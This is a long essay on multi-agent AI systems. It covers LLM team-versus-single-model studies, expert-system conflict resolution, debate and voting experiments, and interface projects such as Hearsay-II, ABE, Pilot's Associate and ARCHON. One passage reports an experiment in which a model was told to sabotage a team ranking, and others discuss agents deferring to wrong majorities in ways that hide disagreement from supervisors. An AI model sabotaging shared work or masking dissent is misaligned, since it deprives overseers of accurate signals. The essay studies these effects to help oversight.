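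With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single models averaged 41.8 percent and the best kind of team, in which two agents debated, averaged 38.8 percent. At 10,000 tokens the gap almost disappeared, with the single models at 42.6 percent and the best kind of team at 42.3 percent. The teams did better at 100 tokens, but the models hardly reasoned at all at that limit.

Tran and Kiela explain the pattern with a theorem from information theory. If Y is the right answer, C is everything the single model can read, and M is the set of messages that agents write on the basis of C, then

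I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising a document cannot add information about the answer, and it may lose some. The theorem would settle the matter if models made perfect use of everything they read, but they don't. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 percent of the tokens in the context with random ones, a team that worked in sequence did better than the single model. The inequality also does not cover agents that look up new facts or run programs, because their messages then contain information that was not in C.

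Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies, including Tran and Kiela's. Many studies compare a team with one answer from one model, but one model can also answer several times and take a vote. Teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with the vote. Across all the comparisons with a vote or a matched budget, teams averaged 4.2 percentage points lower. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of teams, so this average probably makes teams look worse than the whole literature would.

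Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran new experiments with a small Llama model. On 250 difficult multiple-choice questions, a debate among five copies scored 56.7 percent and a vote over independent answers scored 58.1 percent, a difference too small to show which was better. But all five debaters agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 percent of the questions, while the five independent answers matched on a wrong one for only 2.4 percent. A supervisor who looks for disagreement as a sign of mistakes would therefore get much less warning from the debate.

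In another experiment, each of the five copies received only part of the evidence. After debating, they chose the right answer 18.2 percent of the time, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A single copy that read all the evidence scored 92.5 percent. Copies of a stronger model would probably share evidence better, but the gap shows how much accuracy a team can lose when no member sees all the evidence.

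Results are more mixed on tasks with tools. In Kim and colleagues' tests of agent teams, large gains on some tasks and large losses on others averaged out to a change of −0.3 percent. One planning task was to craft a wall in a Minecraft-like world. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team under an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to craft the wall, although only the third job was necessary.

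*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the difficulties of teamwork are not confined to small or old models. The study gave simulated users everyday tasks that involved a shared resource, such as the money for a group food order. In all four test settings, the group did better with one agent for everyone than with a separate agent for each user. However, the study did not give the two arrangements equal computation, and an agent that serves one user has a different job from one that serves all of them.

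However, a team can finish sooner than a single agent that uses the same amount of computation. If one agent had done all the work of the thousand in the proof experiment at the same speed, it could have needed more than three years. It might have avoided some duplicated work, but a less efficient team can still be the only practical way to meet a deadline. The proof team also had Lean to reject its mistakes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists outside checking as one of three conditions under which teams can gain. The other two are that the evidence is split between agents and that the models make different errors.

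### What compiling costs a supervisor

A compiled system has fewer points where one specialist's output becomes another's input. HARPY's grammar and dictionary exchanged no ratings during recognition, so no rating could be misinterpreted between them. Teams of language models do lose information at such points. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Tran and Kiela found 124 questions that the single model got right and the sequential team got wrong. In 23 of them, the team wrote the right answer in its intermediate work but did not give it as the final answer.

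The same example shows why dividing work among agents can help a supervisor. A sequential team passes its intermediate steps on as messages, so a person can look for the step where the team lost the answer. A single model works in one continuous train of thought. Tran and Kiela could read that reasoning too, and found nine questions on which the model had lost a right answer in the same way. But developers may not show the reasoning to users, and the model doesn't have to write any of it out fully enough for another agent to use.

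HARPY was easier to inspect than its single network might suggest. A person could read the grammar and pronunciations before compilation and follow the winning path through the network sound by sound. But information about the losing paths was missing. If the right sentence was dropped at segment 12, HARPY never scored its later words, whereas Hearsay-II still had its rejected words on the blackboard at the end. HARPY could have logged the dropped paths, but fixing the fault might then have meant recompiling the network, which could take up to 13 hours, before anyone could test the change.

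End-to-end training also removes the dictionary, so a developer who finds that the recogniser keeps mishearing a surname has no entry to correct. The developer can collect recordings of the name, test whether the accent, noise or neighbouring words make a difference, and train the network further. The developer then has to test other words, because the extra training may have changed how the network handles them.

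The comparisons at equal compute give a rough estimate of how much keeping the steps visible lowers scores. At 1,000 thinking tokens, Tran and Kiela's sequential team scored 37.9 percent, 3.9 points below the single model. Few people would accept that loss on quiz questions if nobody was going to read the messages. It could be worthwhile if a reviewer reads them and catches more errors than dividing the work causes, but this has to be measured with the reviewer included. There is much less reason to accept the loss when the final result can be checked reliably, as proofs can be in Lean.

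## Conflict: what to do when specialists disagree

HARPY's specialists could not disagree during recognition, because one procedure scored every path through one network. A system that keeps its specialists separate needs a way to handle incompatible results, usually called conflict resolution. Builders of expert systems also used that term for choosing the order in which a program's rules run, so a reader may wrongly think that a program doing only this is settling disagreements.

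### Two meanings of the term

Many expert systems stored knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Several rules often applied at once, and the program had to choose one to run, or "fire". In OPS5, a programming language for such systems, this choice was called conflict resolution. UT Austin's *Conflict Resolution* explains that OPS5 never let a rule fire twice on the same data, which prevented endless loops. It then favoured rules that used the most recent data, so the program tended to follow one line of reasoning before turning to another. Many systems also preferred the most specific rule. In an example from the lecture notes *Conflict resolution*, a rule for something that has wings and swims goes ahead of a rule for anything that has wings.

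Rules that compete in this way need not contradict each other. One might record a patient's age and another might order a blood test, and the program can fire both in turn. Choosing which to fire first is a control decision, like those of Hearsay-II's scheduler. In the other sense, two results conflict when they cannot both be right. Balzer and colleagues use the word both ways in their paper on Hearsay-III. They mention the conflict-resolution mechanisms of rule-based systems, and they also call two interpretations conflicting if they occupy the same place at the same level of the blackboard.

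The order in which rules run can settle a disagreement without anyone noticing. Suppose two rules recommend different antibiotics, and each applies only while the patient has no prescription. Whichever rule runs first writes the prescription, and the other no longer applies. The patient's record then contains one recommendation and no sign of the disagreement.

Conflicts are hardest to settle when one specialist is right and the majority is wrong. Suppose a factory pump keeps stopping for a single reason. An electrical specialist and a maintenance specialist both conclude that the motor is worn. A chemical specialist correctly concludes that the liquid has thickened. The other two ruled this out because a broken temperature sensor showed that the liquid was warm, and warm liquid flows easily. The chemical specialist used a laboratory sample instead.

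### Letting the ratings decide

When hypotheses were incompatible, Hearsay-II generally preferred the one with the higher rating. If the two specialists rate the worn motor at 85 and 80, and the chemical specialist rates the thickened liquid at 75, the motor wins, as it would in a vote. Good calibration might not help, because both specialists who favored the motor relied on the same broken sensor.

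Hearsay-II's design allowed another method, which the team never used. Erman and Lesser suggest that the system could have called a specialist whose only job was to tell apart two similar words, such as "sit" and "split". The specialist could ignore what the words have in common and look for the sounds that only "split" contains. They thought the method probably went unused because the blackboard made hypotheses hard to analyse in context, though they also considered that speech understanding might not need such specialists.

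For the pump, a specialist of this kind might disconnect the motor and run it alone. If the motor runs normally, it is not worn, and the majority is wrong. The method works here because it adds new evidence, whereas comparing ratings only reuses existing evidence. But somebody must have foreseen that these two faults are easy to confuse and built a test for them, and the system must then choose to run it. A system that runs the test only when ratings are close would have skipped it if the chemical specialist had rated its answer at 40.

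### Keeping alternatives open

A system can also postpone the choice. Hearsay-III had an entry called a Choice Set, which stood in for a decision the system had not yet made. One application, which turned informal descriptions of programs into precise ones, had to interpret the instruction "Send an acknowledgment to the imp and pass the message on to the host", where the imp is a piece of network equipment. The instruction might run in parallel or in sequence with the part of the program the system had already worked out. A Choice Set stored both readings, and other specialists could build on it as they would on any other entry. A specialist could later choose one reading permanently, or choose it in a separate context so that the system could go back and try the other.

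Postponing a choice is only useful if the system can later work out what depends on it. Truth maintenance, which Jon Doyle developed at MIT in the late 1970s, makes this possible by recording the reasons for each of a program's beliefs. When the program finds a contradiction, it traces the reasons back to the underlying assumptions, withdraws one, and then withdraws every belief that depended on it. In the factory, it would trace the dispute to two assumptions, that the sensor works and that the laboratory sample came from the right tank, and would have to withdraw one of them. Despite its name, truth maintenance only keeps beliefs consistent, so it doesn't ensure that the program withdraws the assumption about the sensor.

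Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version, published in 1986, does not have to pick. It labels each conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows:

- worn motor: {the sensor works}
- thickened liquid: {the sample is from the right tank}

Because there is only one fault, the two assumptions cannot both be true, and the program records that combination as contradictory. It can still reason under either assumption. The labels show a supervisor that both votes for the motor depend on a single sensor, so checking that sensor would resolve the disagreement.

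Maintaining the labels can take a lot of computation, since 20 assumptions can form more than a million combinations, although the program needs to store only the smallest relevant ones. An unstated assumption is more dangerous. If the programmers of the electrical specialist assumed the sensor was reliable but never listed that assumption, "worn motor" would appear to follow from no assumptions, and the program would treat it as certain. It would then conclude that the sample must be wrong and reject the correct diagnosis.

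Both versions assume that one program can see all the beliefs, which is often untrue when specialists run separately. Castillo Hern observes in a review of the field, *On distributed artificial intelligence*, that each agent then knows only part of the world, and that these partial views may become inconsistent. David Bridgeland and Michael Huhns proposed a more modest standard in 1990. Each program must keep its own beliefs consistent, and programs that share a belief must all hold it or all drop it, but their private beliefs may contradict one another. Bridgeland and Huhns's algorithm finds an arrangement that meets these conditions if one exists, and otherwise reports failure.

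This saves a lot of communication, but what happens to the pump depends on what the specialists share. If they share the belief that the liquid is thin, the laboratory result contradicts it, and the system has to deal with the conflict. If the chemical specialist keeps its result private, every condition is met and the factory replaces the motor.

### Negotiation

Some disagreements are about what to do rather than what is true. Mark Klein studied how people resolve conflicts when they design something together, and around 1990 built a system in which several specialist programs cooperated to design computer networks. Klein's main idea was that knowledge about conflicts is separate from knowledge about networks. The system had a hierarchy of conflict types, with general advice for each. It identified the type of conflict, got details from the specialists, and turned the advice into a specific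 proposal. Suppose one program requires a cheap cable and another requires a connection too fast for that cable. The general advice might be to find out why each program has its requirement, and then look for another way to meet one of the requirements.

Victor Lesser, who had helped build Hearsay-II, and Susan Lander developed a framework called TEAM in the early 1990s. In one application, separate programs designed the parts of a steam condenser, including its pump, motor and heat exchanger. One program proposed part of a design, and others extended or criticised it. If they couldn't find a design that met every program's requirements, a program could relax one of its own. For example, if the pump needed more power than any suitable motor could supply, the pump program might accept a slower flow.

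Compromise makes much less sense in diagnosis than in design, because many designs may be acceptable, but the liquid has either thickened or not. The three factory specialists might settle on a cheap motor repair, which would give the majority most of what it wanted but leave the pump broken. Klein's approach could do better if its hierarchy included disputes caused by different measurements, with advice to repeat the measurements. The specialists could also negotiate about the next step instead of the diagnosis, and agree to check the sensor before anyone orders a motor.

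### Working together without agreement

Carl Hewitt, also at MIT, argued in the 1980s that large information systems, which he called open systems, will never be fully consistent. Their parts belong to different people, run at the same time and constantly receive new information, and no central authority can check everything. In an office, for example, the sales and accounts departments may have different figures for the same order and both still get their work done. Hewitt therefore wanted programs to reason within small, consistent bodies of knowledge, and to use debate and negotiation where these contradict one another.

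In the late 1980s, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star presented researchers on distributed AI with an explanation of how people with different views manage to cooperate. They use what she called boundary objects, which several groups use in different ways but all recognise as the same thing. Star and James Griesemer found examples in the history of a zoology museum in California. Amateur collectors used maps that showed trails and campsites, while the museum's biologists used maps of ecological zones. Both kinds of map had the same outline of California, so the groups could work together without agreeing on what was important about a place.

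A fault report could do this job in the factory. It would record when the pump stopped, the motor current and the laboratory result, and each specialist could use it for its own purposes. The chemical specialist could add its result without having to win an argument, so the minority's evidence would be kept. But a shared form can also hide a dispute. If it has a box for "overload", the electrical specialist may tick it to mean a bad motor while the chemical specialist ticks it to mean a thick liquid, and a manager may think they agree. The factory also has to repair something eventually. Hewitt and Star explain how work can go on while people disagree, but not how to choose the right repair.

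### Voting and debate among language models

Current systems mostly settle disagreements by a vote, a debate or a judge's decision, although Han and Zhang's blackboard system has a special agent for conflicts. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes two common kinds of debate. In one, several models answer separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own over two or three rounds. In the other, two models argue opposite sides and a judge chooses the winner or asks for another round.

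*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether debate improves on a vote taken before any discussion. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven tests, covering subjects including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The debates took three forms, each run with two, three and five rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, the simple vote averaged 76.9 percent and the best debate 73.8 percent. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4 and 69.9 percent.

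The whole difference between voting and debate for Qwen comes from the arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99 percent and the debate 76. On the other six tests, the same debate averaged 73.4 percent and the vote 73.2. Llama's vote was still about two points ahead with arithmetic excluded. The study is therefore stronger evidence that debate adds little than that it does harm.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They represent an agent's belief by a weight c for the correct answer and a weight w for wrong ones, so that the chance of a correct answer is

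p = c / (c + w)

After each round, the agent adds the numbers of correct and wrong answers it has just read to these weights. Suppose five agents each start with weights of 3 and 2, so p is 60 percent. Each then reads five answers, including its own. On average, three are correct and two are wrong, so the average weights become 6 and 4, and p is still 60 percent. A particular debate may move the group towards the truth or away from it, but the average p across debates stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.

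Debate can still make a majority vote less accurate. If five agents are each right 60 percent of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 68 percent of the time. If debate leads all five to the same answer but leaves their individual accuracy unchanged, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the quality of the reasons. If a correct argument is more persuasive than a wrong one, the average should rise. This is most likely when the other agents can check the argument themselves, as in a logic puzzle.

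In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested debate among AI models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Three models discussed each character in turn, revised their answers and then voted on every character's role. In puzzles with four characters, the voted solution was completely right in 17 percent of cases before the debate and 69 percent after it. With eight characters, the share rose from 3 to 36 percent. A separate model broke ties, but this cannot explain the whole gain, because the models' individual accuracy on the four-character puzzles also rose from 35 to 77 percent. The study made no comparison with models given the same extra time to think alone, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the puzzle rather than from debating it.

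Even on these puzzles, agents that began in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong. They corrected themselves in 34.4 percent of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that did best at this, and in 3.6 percent with a smaller version of it. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) also reports that agents with the right answer were most likely to abandon it when no other agent agreed. The chemical specialist starts in this position. Its best chance of persuading the others is to give them something they can check, such as the suggestion that the sensor is broken. Its chances are poor if they can only read its opinion.

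### When the group knows who the expert is

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is enough to tell a group which member to trust. Teams of four models, none with a special role, held four rounds of open discussion and then voted. Some tasks came from psychological research on human teams, such as ranking 15 items by their value to astronauts stranded on the Moon. The researchers gave one model the official reasons for the correct ranking. In some trials they also told the team that this model was the expert, using instructions they had refined to encourage the others to defer to it.

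The teams did much worse than the expert working alone. On the Moon task, their error was 79 percent larger when they did not know who the expert was, and 82 percent larger when they did. On a similar task about a shipwreck, the figures were 56 and 59 percent. Naming the expert made no clear difference on these two tasks, although it helped somewhat on a third, about a student election.

The transcripts suggest why. In one, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because spacesuits control their own temperature. Another model replied that both sides had a point and proposed eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three tasks, teams that compromised more had significantly larger errors, and teams that deferred to the expert had smaller ones. Larger teams also did worse. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are small, old models, so newer ones may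 defer more readily.

Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger models on 100 questions from each of five standard tests. For each question, they counted whichever model did best as the expert. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows what a team would score if it chose a correct answer whenever any member had one.

| Test | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one model correct |
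|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79.0 |

The paper's best-known result is that teams fell short by 6.3 to 41.1 percent. The larger figure is the shortfall of teams that did not know who the expert was, measured against the ideal in the last column, although the paper's summary links it to teams that did know. When the researchers named the expert, the largest shortfall was about 24 percent. The uninformed teams scored at most two points below the best single model on four tests (one or two questions in a hundred) and clearly below it only in mathematics. Teams that knew the expert beat the best single model on four of the five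 tests.

The ranking tasks are therefore much stronger evidence for the claim in the paper's title than the standard tests. Rankings also make compromise easy, because there is always a position between two others. Two answers to a factual question usually have no midpoint, so a model has to keep its answer or change it.

The same tendency to compromise also protected the team's result, which hardly changed when the researchers told one member to sabotage the ranking. A lone expert and a lone saboteur look much alike to the rest of the group, because each disagrees with everybody else. Unless the group examines their evidence, it can't give the expert more influence without giving the saboteur more too.

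### Asking a judge to find the correct minority

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the lone dissenter is right. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic debated 1,754 questions for two rounds. They ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those, about one in four. Always siding with the minority would have lowered overall accuracy by 19.2 percentage points, so disagreement alone is a poor reason to overrule a majority.

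The researchers then had GPT-4o read the debates and decide. It overruled the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. He et al. think the judge shared the debaters' blind spots. A small statistical program did better using signs such as whether the minority had introduced new arguments and how much support each side's reasoning had received, plus some quality scores from GPT-4o. It overruled the majority correctly 39 times and wrongly 9 times, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. This gain is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose a different threshold for each test using the same results they scored the program on. With one threshold for all the tests, the gain was 1.1 points.

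Even the better program identified fewer than a quarter of the cases in which the minority was right. It also needed several hundred past disagreements with known answers, which a factory with an unusual fault would not have.

### Should the system settle disagreements or show them?

There is a good case for letting the system settle disagreements between specialists. In He and colleagues' experiment, a supervisor reviewing every dispute would have had to examine 39 percent of the questions, and the majority was right in about three-quarters of those disputes. A person with no more information than GPT-4o might also make the results worse by overruling the majority too often. Showing a disagreement to a supervisor is useful only if the supervisor has time to examine it and can learn something the models did not know.

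But when models settle a disagreement by discussion, their supervisor can lose the warning that the disagreement gave. WinoGrande, one of the tests in the same study, has only two possible answers to each question, so its results are easy to separate. After the debates, the models were split on 150 questions, and the majority was wrong on 14 percent of them. They were unanimous on the other 182, and the published totals imply that about 16 percent of those answers were wrong. A supervisor who saw only the final votes would have had no reason to trust the unanimous answers more. The debates may have produced some of this agreement, so it would help to see the models' answers from before the discussion too.

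Agents can also give in to other agents without losing the information that supported their original answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Each model answered alone, then answered again after three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The rate of giving in ranged from 8 percent for one Qwen model to 90 percent for a Llama model.

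Ni and Zou then looked in the models' internal activity for the unstated fact in the middle of the question, in this case Spain, using a method that lists the words a model is closest to producing at each stage of its processing. In three of the four models, agents that had given in still had the original country, or the equivalent fact, among the top 100 candidates 22 to 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated one. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the agent found a fault in its original reasoning. The result does not prove that the agents privately disagreed, since a model can work out "Spain" from the question whatever answer it then gives.

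In the study, hiding the smaller Qwen model's own first answer from it made it give in 89 percent of the time, up from 8 percent. A system should therefore record each specialist's answer before any discussion, and it may help to keep that answer visible to the specialist afterwards.

For routine work that is easy to undo, a supervisor can reasonably let the system take a vote and keep the first answers on file. The supervisor should see the dispute when a mistake would be expensive, or when the dissenting specialist used evidence that the others did not have. Both are true of the pump. A useful report would be two sentences: "Two specialists blame the motor, and both relied on the temperature sensor. One blames the liquid, because of a laboratory sample." A supervisor who reads this will probably check the sensor before buying a motor.

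## Interfaces: joining expert systems that were built separately

The three factory specialists disagree about the pump, but they can read each other's conclusions, which programs built by separate teams often cannot do. To join such programs, developers need an interface, which consists of a format and a set of assumptions about what the other program does. The format might be "send the temperature as a number", and the assumptions might be that the program measures in Celsius and sends nothing if the sensor fails. Software can check the format automatically, but the assumptions are often undocumented, and a program can break one while still sending correctly formatted numbers.

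### How much a specialist should know about the others

The designers of Hearsay-II at first wanted its specialists, called knowledge sources, to be completely independent. Each was to be built without assumptions about which others existed, or how many, and had to keep working if any others were missing. Looking back on the project, Erman and Lesser concluded that the drawbacks of complete independence outweighed the benefits.

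Specialists did extra computation because they could not rely on assumptions about what the others would do. The syllable specialist of January 1976 could not assume that sounds would appear on the blackboard in any particular order, so every new sound triggered it, and it had to run again for each syllable that the sound might affect. After the September redesign, all the segments were in place before it ran, so it could treat its input as complete. Specialists also needed locks on the blackboard because they made no assumptions about what the others might change. In the simulation of parallel running, these locks added an overhead of between 50 and 100 percent.

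Two other specialists had to be matched more closely. One used the grammar to predict several hundred words that might come next to a phrase, and the other compared those words with the sound and rejected all but about twenty. Creating a separate hypothesis for each predicted word would have taken too much computation. The programmers instead attached a compact list of the words to the phrase, so both specialists had to use the same list format.

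Erman and Lesser did not think this made the system less modular. A specialist needed some other specialist to do certain work, but it did not matter which one, so programmers could still replace either of them. They could also run only the specialists for words and phrases, or only those for words and the levels below them, without changing any specialist.

This is good evidence that limited knowledge works better than none, but it comes from a single research group that could change both sides of an interface. The new assumptions also made the system easier to break in one respect. If somebody had let segments and syllables run in any order again, the syllable specialist might have missed sounds that arrived late, even though every hypothesis would still have had the right format.

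### ABE: wrapping programs from elsewhere

Two of Hearsay-II's builders, Lee Erman and Frederick Hayes-Roth, returned to the problem in the 1980s at Teknowledge, a company founded mainly by AI researchers from Stanford. DARPA funded their work through Strategic Computing, a programme that ran from 1983 to 1993 and was meant to turn advances in computing into military applications. The agency wanted general tools for building expert systems because Mycin had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules, and it hoped for systems with tens of thousands (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). It received fifty proposals for work on expert systems and chose Teknowledge's as its main attempt at a general tool, with a first budget of $1.8 million over two years.

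The result was ABE, short for "A Better Environment". *Frameworks for developing intelligent systems* (Hayes-Roth, Davidson and colleagues, 1991) describes its purpose as building cooperative systems from modular components of different kinds. Each module communicated by sending messages over a network. A module that contained other modules also had a controller, which managed their messages and divided computing time among them. Developers could import an existing program by putting it inside a wrapper, a layer of code that translated between the program and ABE. ABE treated the imported program as a black box and could not analyse its code.

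The builders' progress report in Baumann's *Expert Systems Workshop* (1986) describes a test of this idea. The builders had made a system that watched for events that would disrupt a plan and then revised the plan, with one version for air strikes and another for personal travel. In the air-strike version, they replaced their own simple replanning module with a much larger program from the Mitre Corporation. On the screen, a developer made the change by deleting one box from a diagram and connecting another. Importing the program was harder than editing the diagram, and the report thanks an Air Force lieutenant for "valuable help in importing" it.

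The same system showed that an interface can include assumptions about timing. When a plan failed, the user would probably want an explanation before the system started to replan. In the first version, each module ran when its inputs arrived, so it was hard to specify that the explanation should come first. The builders moved the modules to a blackboard framework and added a scheduling specialist that put the two tasks in the right order. They could reuse the modules because no module's code set the order of work.

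Roland and Shiman judged that ABE "came in late and deficient". Its aim of combining components regardless of the machines they ran on proved too ambitious. ABE was also written in LISP, a language popular in AI research, but General Motors, one of Teknowledge's main investors, wanted its expert systems in the more widely used language C. Teknowledge could not use money from its second DARPA contract to translate ABE. In 1987, DARPA appointed Jack Schwartz as its new head of computing research. He doubted that expert systems had any general principles for such a tool to capture, and made it clear that support would end with the existing contract.

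By Hayes-Roth's account, ABE helped developers prototype a planning system for the Pacific Fleet and model and assemble Pilot's Associate, a system for fighter pilots. But Roland and Shiman write that Teknowledge never produced a version of ABE that worked on the programme's applications. Both accounts can be true if ABE was useful for prototypes but not for finished systems. Hayes-Roth concluded that, at least in the near term, joining different components would "require intelligence on the part of developers".

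A second company, IntelliCorp, had a similar contract and ran into a management problem. Its research director left in October 1987, and the remaining researchers each concentrated on one part of the tool. According to Roland and Shiman, the parts did not connect because nobody worked on connecting them.

### Twenty-five days instead of 250

Between 1990 and 1995, a team led by what became Lockheed Martin built a more successful descendant of ABE, a testbed for the Air Force that used ABE as its basis. *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Technology Testbed* (Zapriala, Geigel and colleagues, 1995) reports that the team joined nine independently developed components in 25 days, while a "similar" effort on Pilot's Associate had taken about 250 days.

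The tenfold improvement is the developers' own estimate, and the two jobs may have differed in ways that had little to do with the testbed. Members of the team had already learned from working on Pilot's Associate. The nine components formed a demonstration for a command centre, whereas Pilot's Associate was meant for a cockpit. Even so, 25 days for nine programs is a good result, and some of the saving must have come from the testbed, which could generate much of the wrapper code automatically.

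The testbed also separated two jobs. A "component embedder", who needed to know something about the program being wrapped, wrote the wrapper. An "application architect" then connected the wrapped modules without needing to understand the underlying communication system. This saves effort, but the architect depends on the embedder to notice any assumption that will not hold in the new system.

The most useful feature for a supervisor was probably the logging tap, which users could place in the application to record events as it ran. Users could also set breakpoints to stop the application at a chosen step. With these tools, they could examine what passed between two programs even if nobody could see inside either one.

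Neither feature could establish that two programs interpreted a message the same way. An alternative design uses a central translator to convert every program's data into one universal representation, but according to the foreword to the testbed's report, "semantic inaccuracies" may creep into the translation. Suppose one program lists an aircraft as "available" if it can fly today, and another does so if it isn't assigned to a mission. A translator that matches the two fields could show a planner an aircraft as available when it is unassigned but can't fly.

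### Pilot's Associate: five programs and one pilot

Pilot's Associate was one of the three applications DARPA used to justify Strategic Computing to Congress. It was supposed to act as a "virtual crew member" that helped a fighter pilot understand the situation and decide what to do. The fullest modern account is the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

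Contractors hired for preliminary studies divided the Pilot's Associate system into parts before the main development began in 1986. They proposed five expert systems, which *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) groups by function. One assessed conditions outside the aircraft and another assessed conditions inside it. Two more made plans, one for the whole mission and one for immediate tactics. The fifth communicated with the pilot.

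The work was also divided between organisations. DARPA funded two versions of Pilot's Associate. McDonnell Aircraft led a team of three companies on one, and Lockheed led eight companies and university groups on the other. Each lead company was willing to pay half the cost of its version, hoping the experience would help it win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter. An Air Force laboratory in Ohio did most of the direct planning. Other DARPA managers were responsible for the speech recognition and faster computers that the system would need, and they did not answer to the managers of Pilot's Associate. If the pilot's interface needed something different from the speech researchers, the project could only ask for it.

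In March 1988, Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight, but the developers expected faster computers to close that gap. A second successful demonstration followed in November 1989.

Once the programs were combined, the pilot sometimes received conflicting advice because each program pursued its own objective. For example, a tactics program might recommend a hard turn to escape a missile while a mission planner recommended staying on course to save fuel. Both messages would have the right format, and each would be sensible given its program's objective. The interface lacked an agreement about which program's objective should take priority at that moment.

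Lockheed's team responded with a "plan and goal graph", which represented the pilot's possible goals and the plans that could serve them. The system used it to infer what the pilot was trying to do and fit its advice to that. If the pilot had already begun to turn away from the missile, the system could infer that survival came before fuel and hold back the advice to stay on course. This is better than a fixed ranking of the five programs, because the right priority changes during a flight. It also adds a new way to fail, because if the system infers the wrong goal, all the advice could be consistent but wrong.

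The Air Force never put Pilot's Associate into service. By about 1991 it was clear that the system could not do some essential tasks, such as recognising certain manoeuvres and predicting where they would leave the aircraft. These were gaps in the specialist systems' knowledge, which a better interface would not have fixed. Banks and Lizza, the project's chief engineer and programme manager at the Air Force laboratory, also pointed to a shortage of methods for verifying knowledge-based systems, which they said was "quickly becoming a program issue" in a passage quoted by the Good Science Project.

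A related Navy project went more smoothly. It also planned five expert systems, for the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet, but installed them one at a time in a test room that received the same data as the headquarters. The first arrived in June 1986 and was soon in use while others were still under development. By 1987, the system could do some tasks in 90 minutes that had taken 15 hours. Headquarters staff can benefit from a single program that does one job well, so the Navy did not have to work out how to join all five before any of them was useful.

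On a companion system for individual ships, security rules made the interface harder to get right. Most of Carnegie-Mellon's researchers had no clearance to see the Navy's data. They developed their software with invented data that they hoped was realistic, then handed over a new version twice a year and waited to hear how it had worked. The Navy could tell them the data's format, but they could check their assumptions about its contents only after each delivery. The Navy sent staff to the university for long stays to help bridge this gap.

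### ARCHON: giving each system a model of the others

ARCHON, a European research project that began in 1989, used expert systems that companies and laboratories already had, so its designers had less freedom to choose the boundaries between them. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, one existing program diagnosed faults in an accelerator's beam and another diagnosed faults in its control system. One kind of fault could easily look like the other, so there was good reason to have the two programs exchange results.

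The project put a wrapper around each program, as ABE did, but its wrappers did more. Each contained a model of the tasks its own program could carry out, and "acquaintance models" that recorded what the other agents could do and what information they could use. The wrapper used these models to decide when to run a task, when to request help from another agent and when to send an unrequested result.

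The best-known application helped engineers at the Spanish electricity company Iberdrola handle faults in its high-voltage network. A fault can set off a flood of alarms. One program analysed the alarms by listing the equipment that might have failed and testing each possibility, which was slow. Another quickly worked out which part of the network had lost power. The faulty equipment had to be connected with that area, so the first program could rule out anything that wasn't. The second program's wrapper had an acquaintance model, which recorded that the alarm program could use this information, so the wrapper sent it without waiting for a request.

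In Hearsay-II, the second program would have posted its result on the blackboard without information about which programs would use it. In ARCHON, each agent's wrapper held models of what other agents needed, which reduced unnecessary messages between programs on different computers. But if developers changed what the alarm program could use, they also had to correct the models of it in other agents' wrappers, or those agents would go on sending the old information.

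Another Iberdrola program diagnosed the same faults from a different set of alarm messages, which included the exact order of events. This gave the engineers a second opinion based on partly different evidence. The ARCHON system went into use in a control room in the mid-1990s, so it got closer to practical use than Pilot's Associate did. Its task was easier in some respects, because its programs shared the goal of finding the fault and restoring power, and engineers in a control room have more time to question advice than a pilot under attack.

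Wrapping an old program still required changes to the program itself. If an expert system was written to run from start to finish, a wrapper could control only when it started. Developers had to divide such a program into tasks that the wrapper could call separately, which required people who understood the original.

### Two present-day protocols

Developers now use published protocols for much of this work. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data sources. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to one another, including agents that belong to different companies. Both companies later handed their protocols to organisations under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software.

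Like ABE's wrapper, an MCP server presents an existing database or program in a standard form. But thousands of developers use MCP's form, so a tool wrapped once can work with many applications. The two protocols specify three things that each of the older projects had to work out for itself.

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Structured requests and results, with a definition of the input each tool accepts | Structured messages, tasks and finished results |
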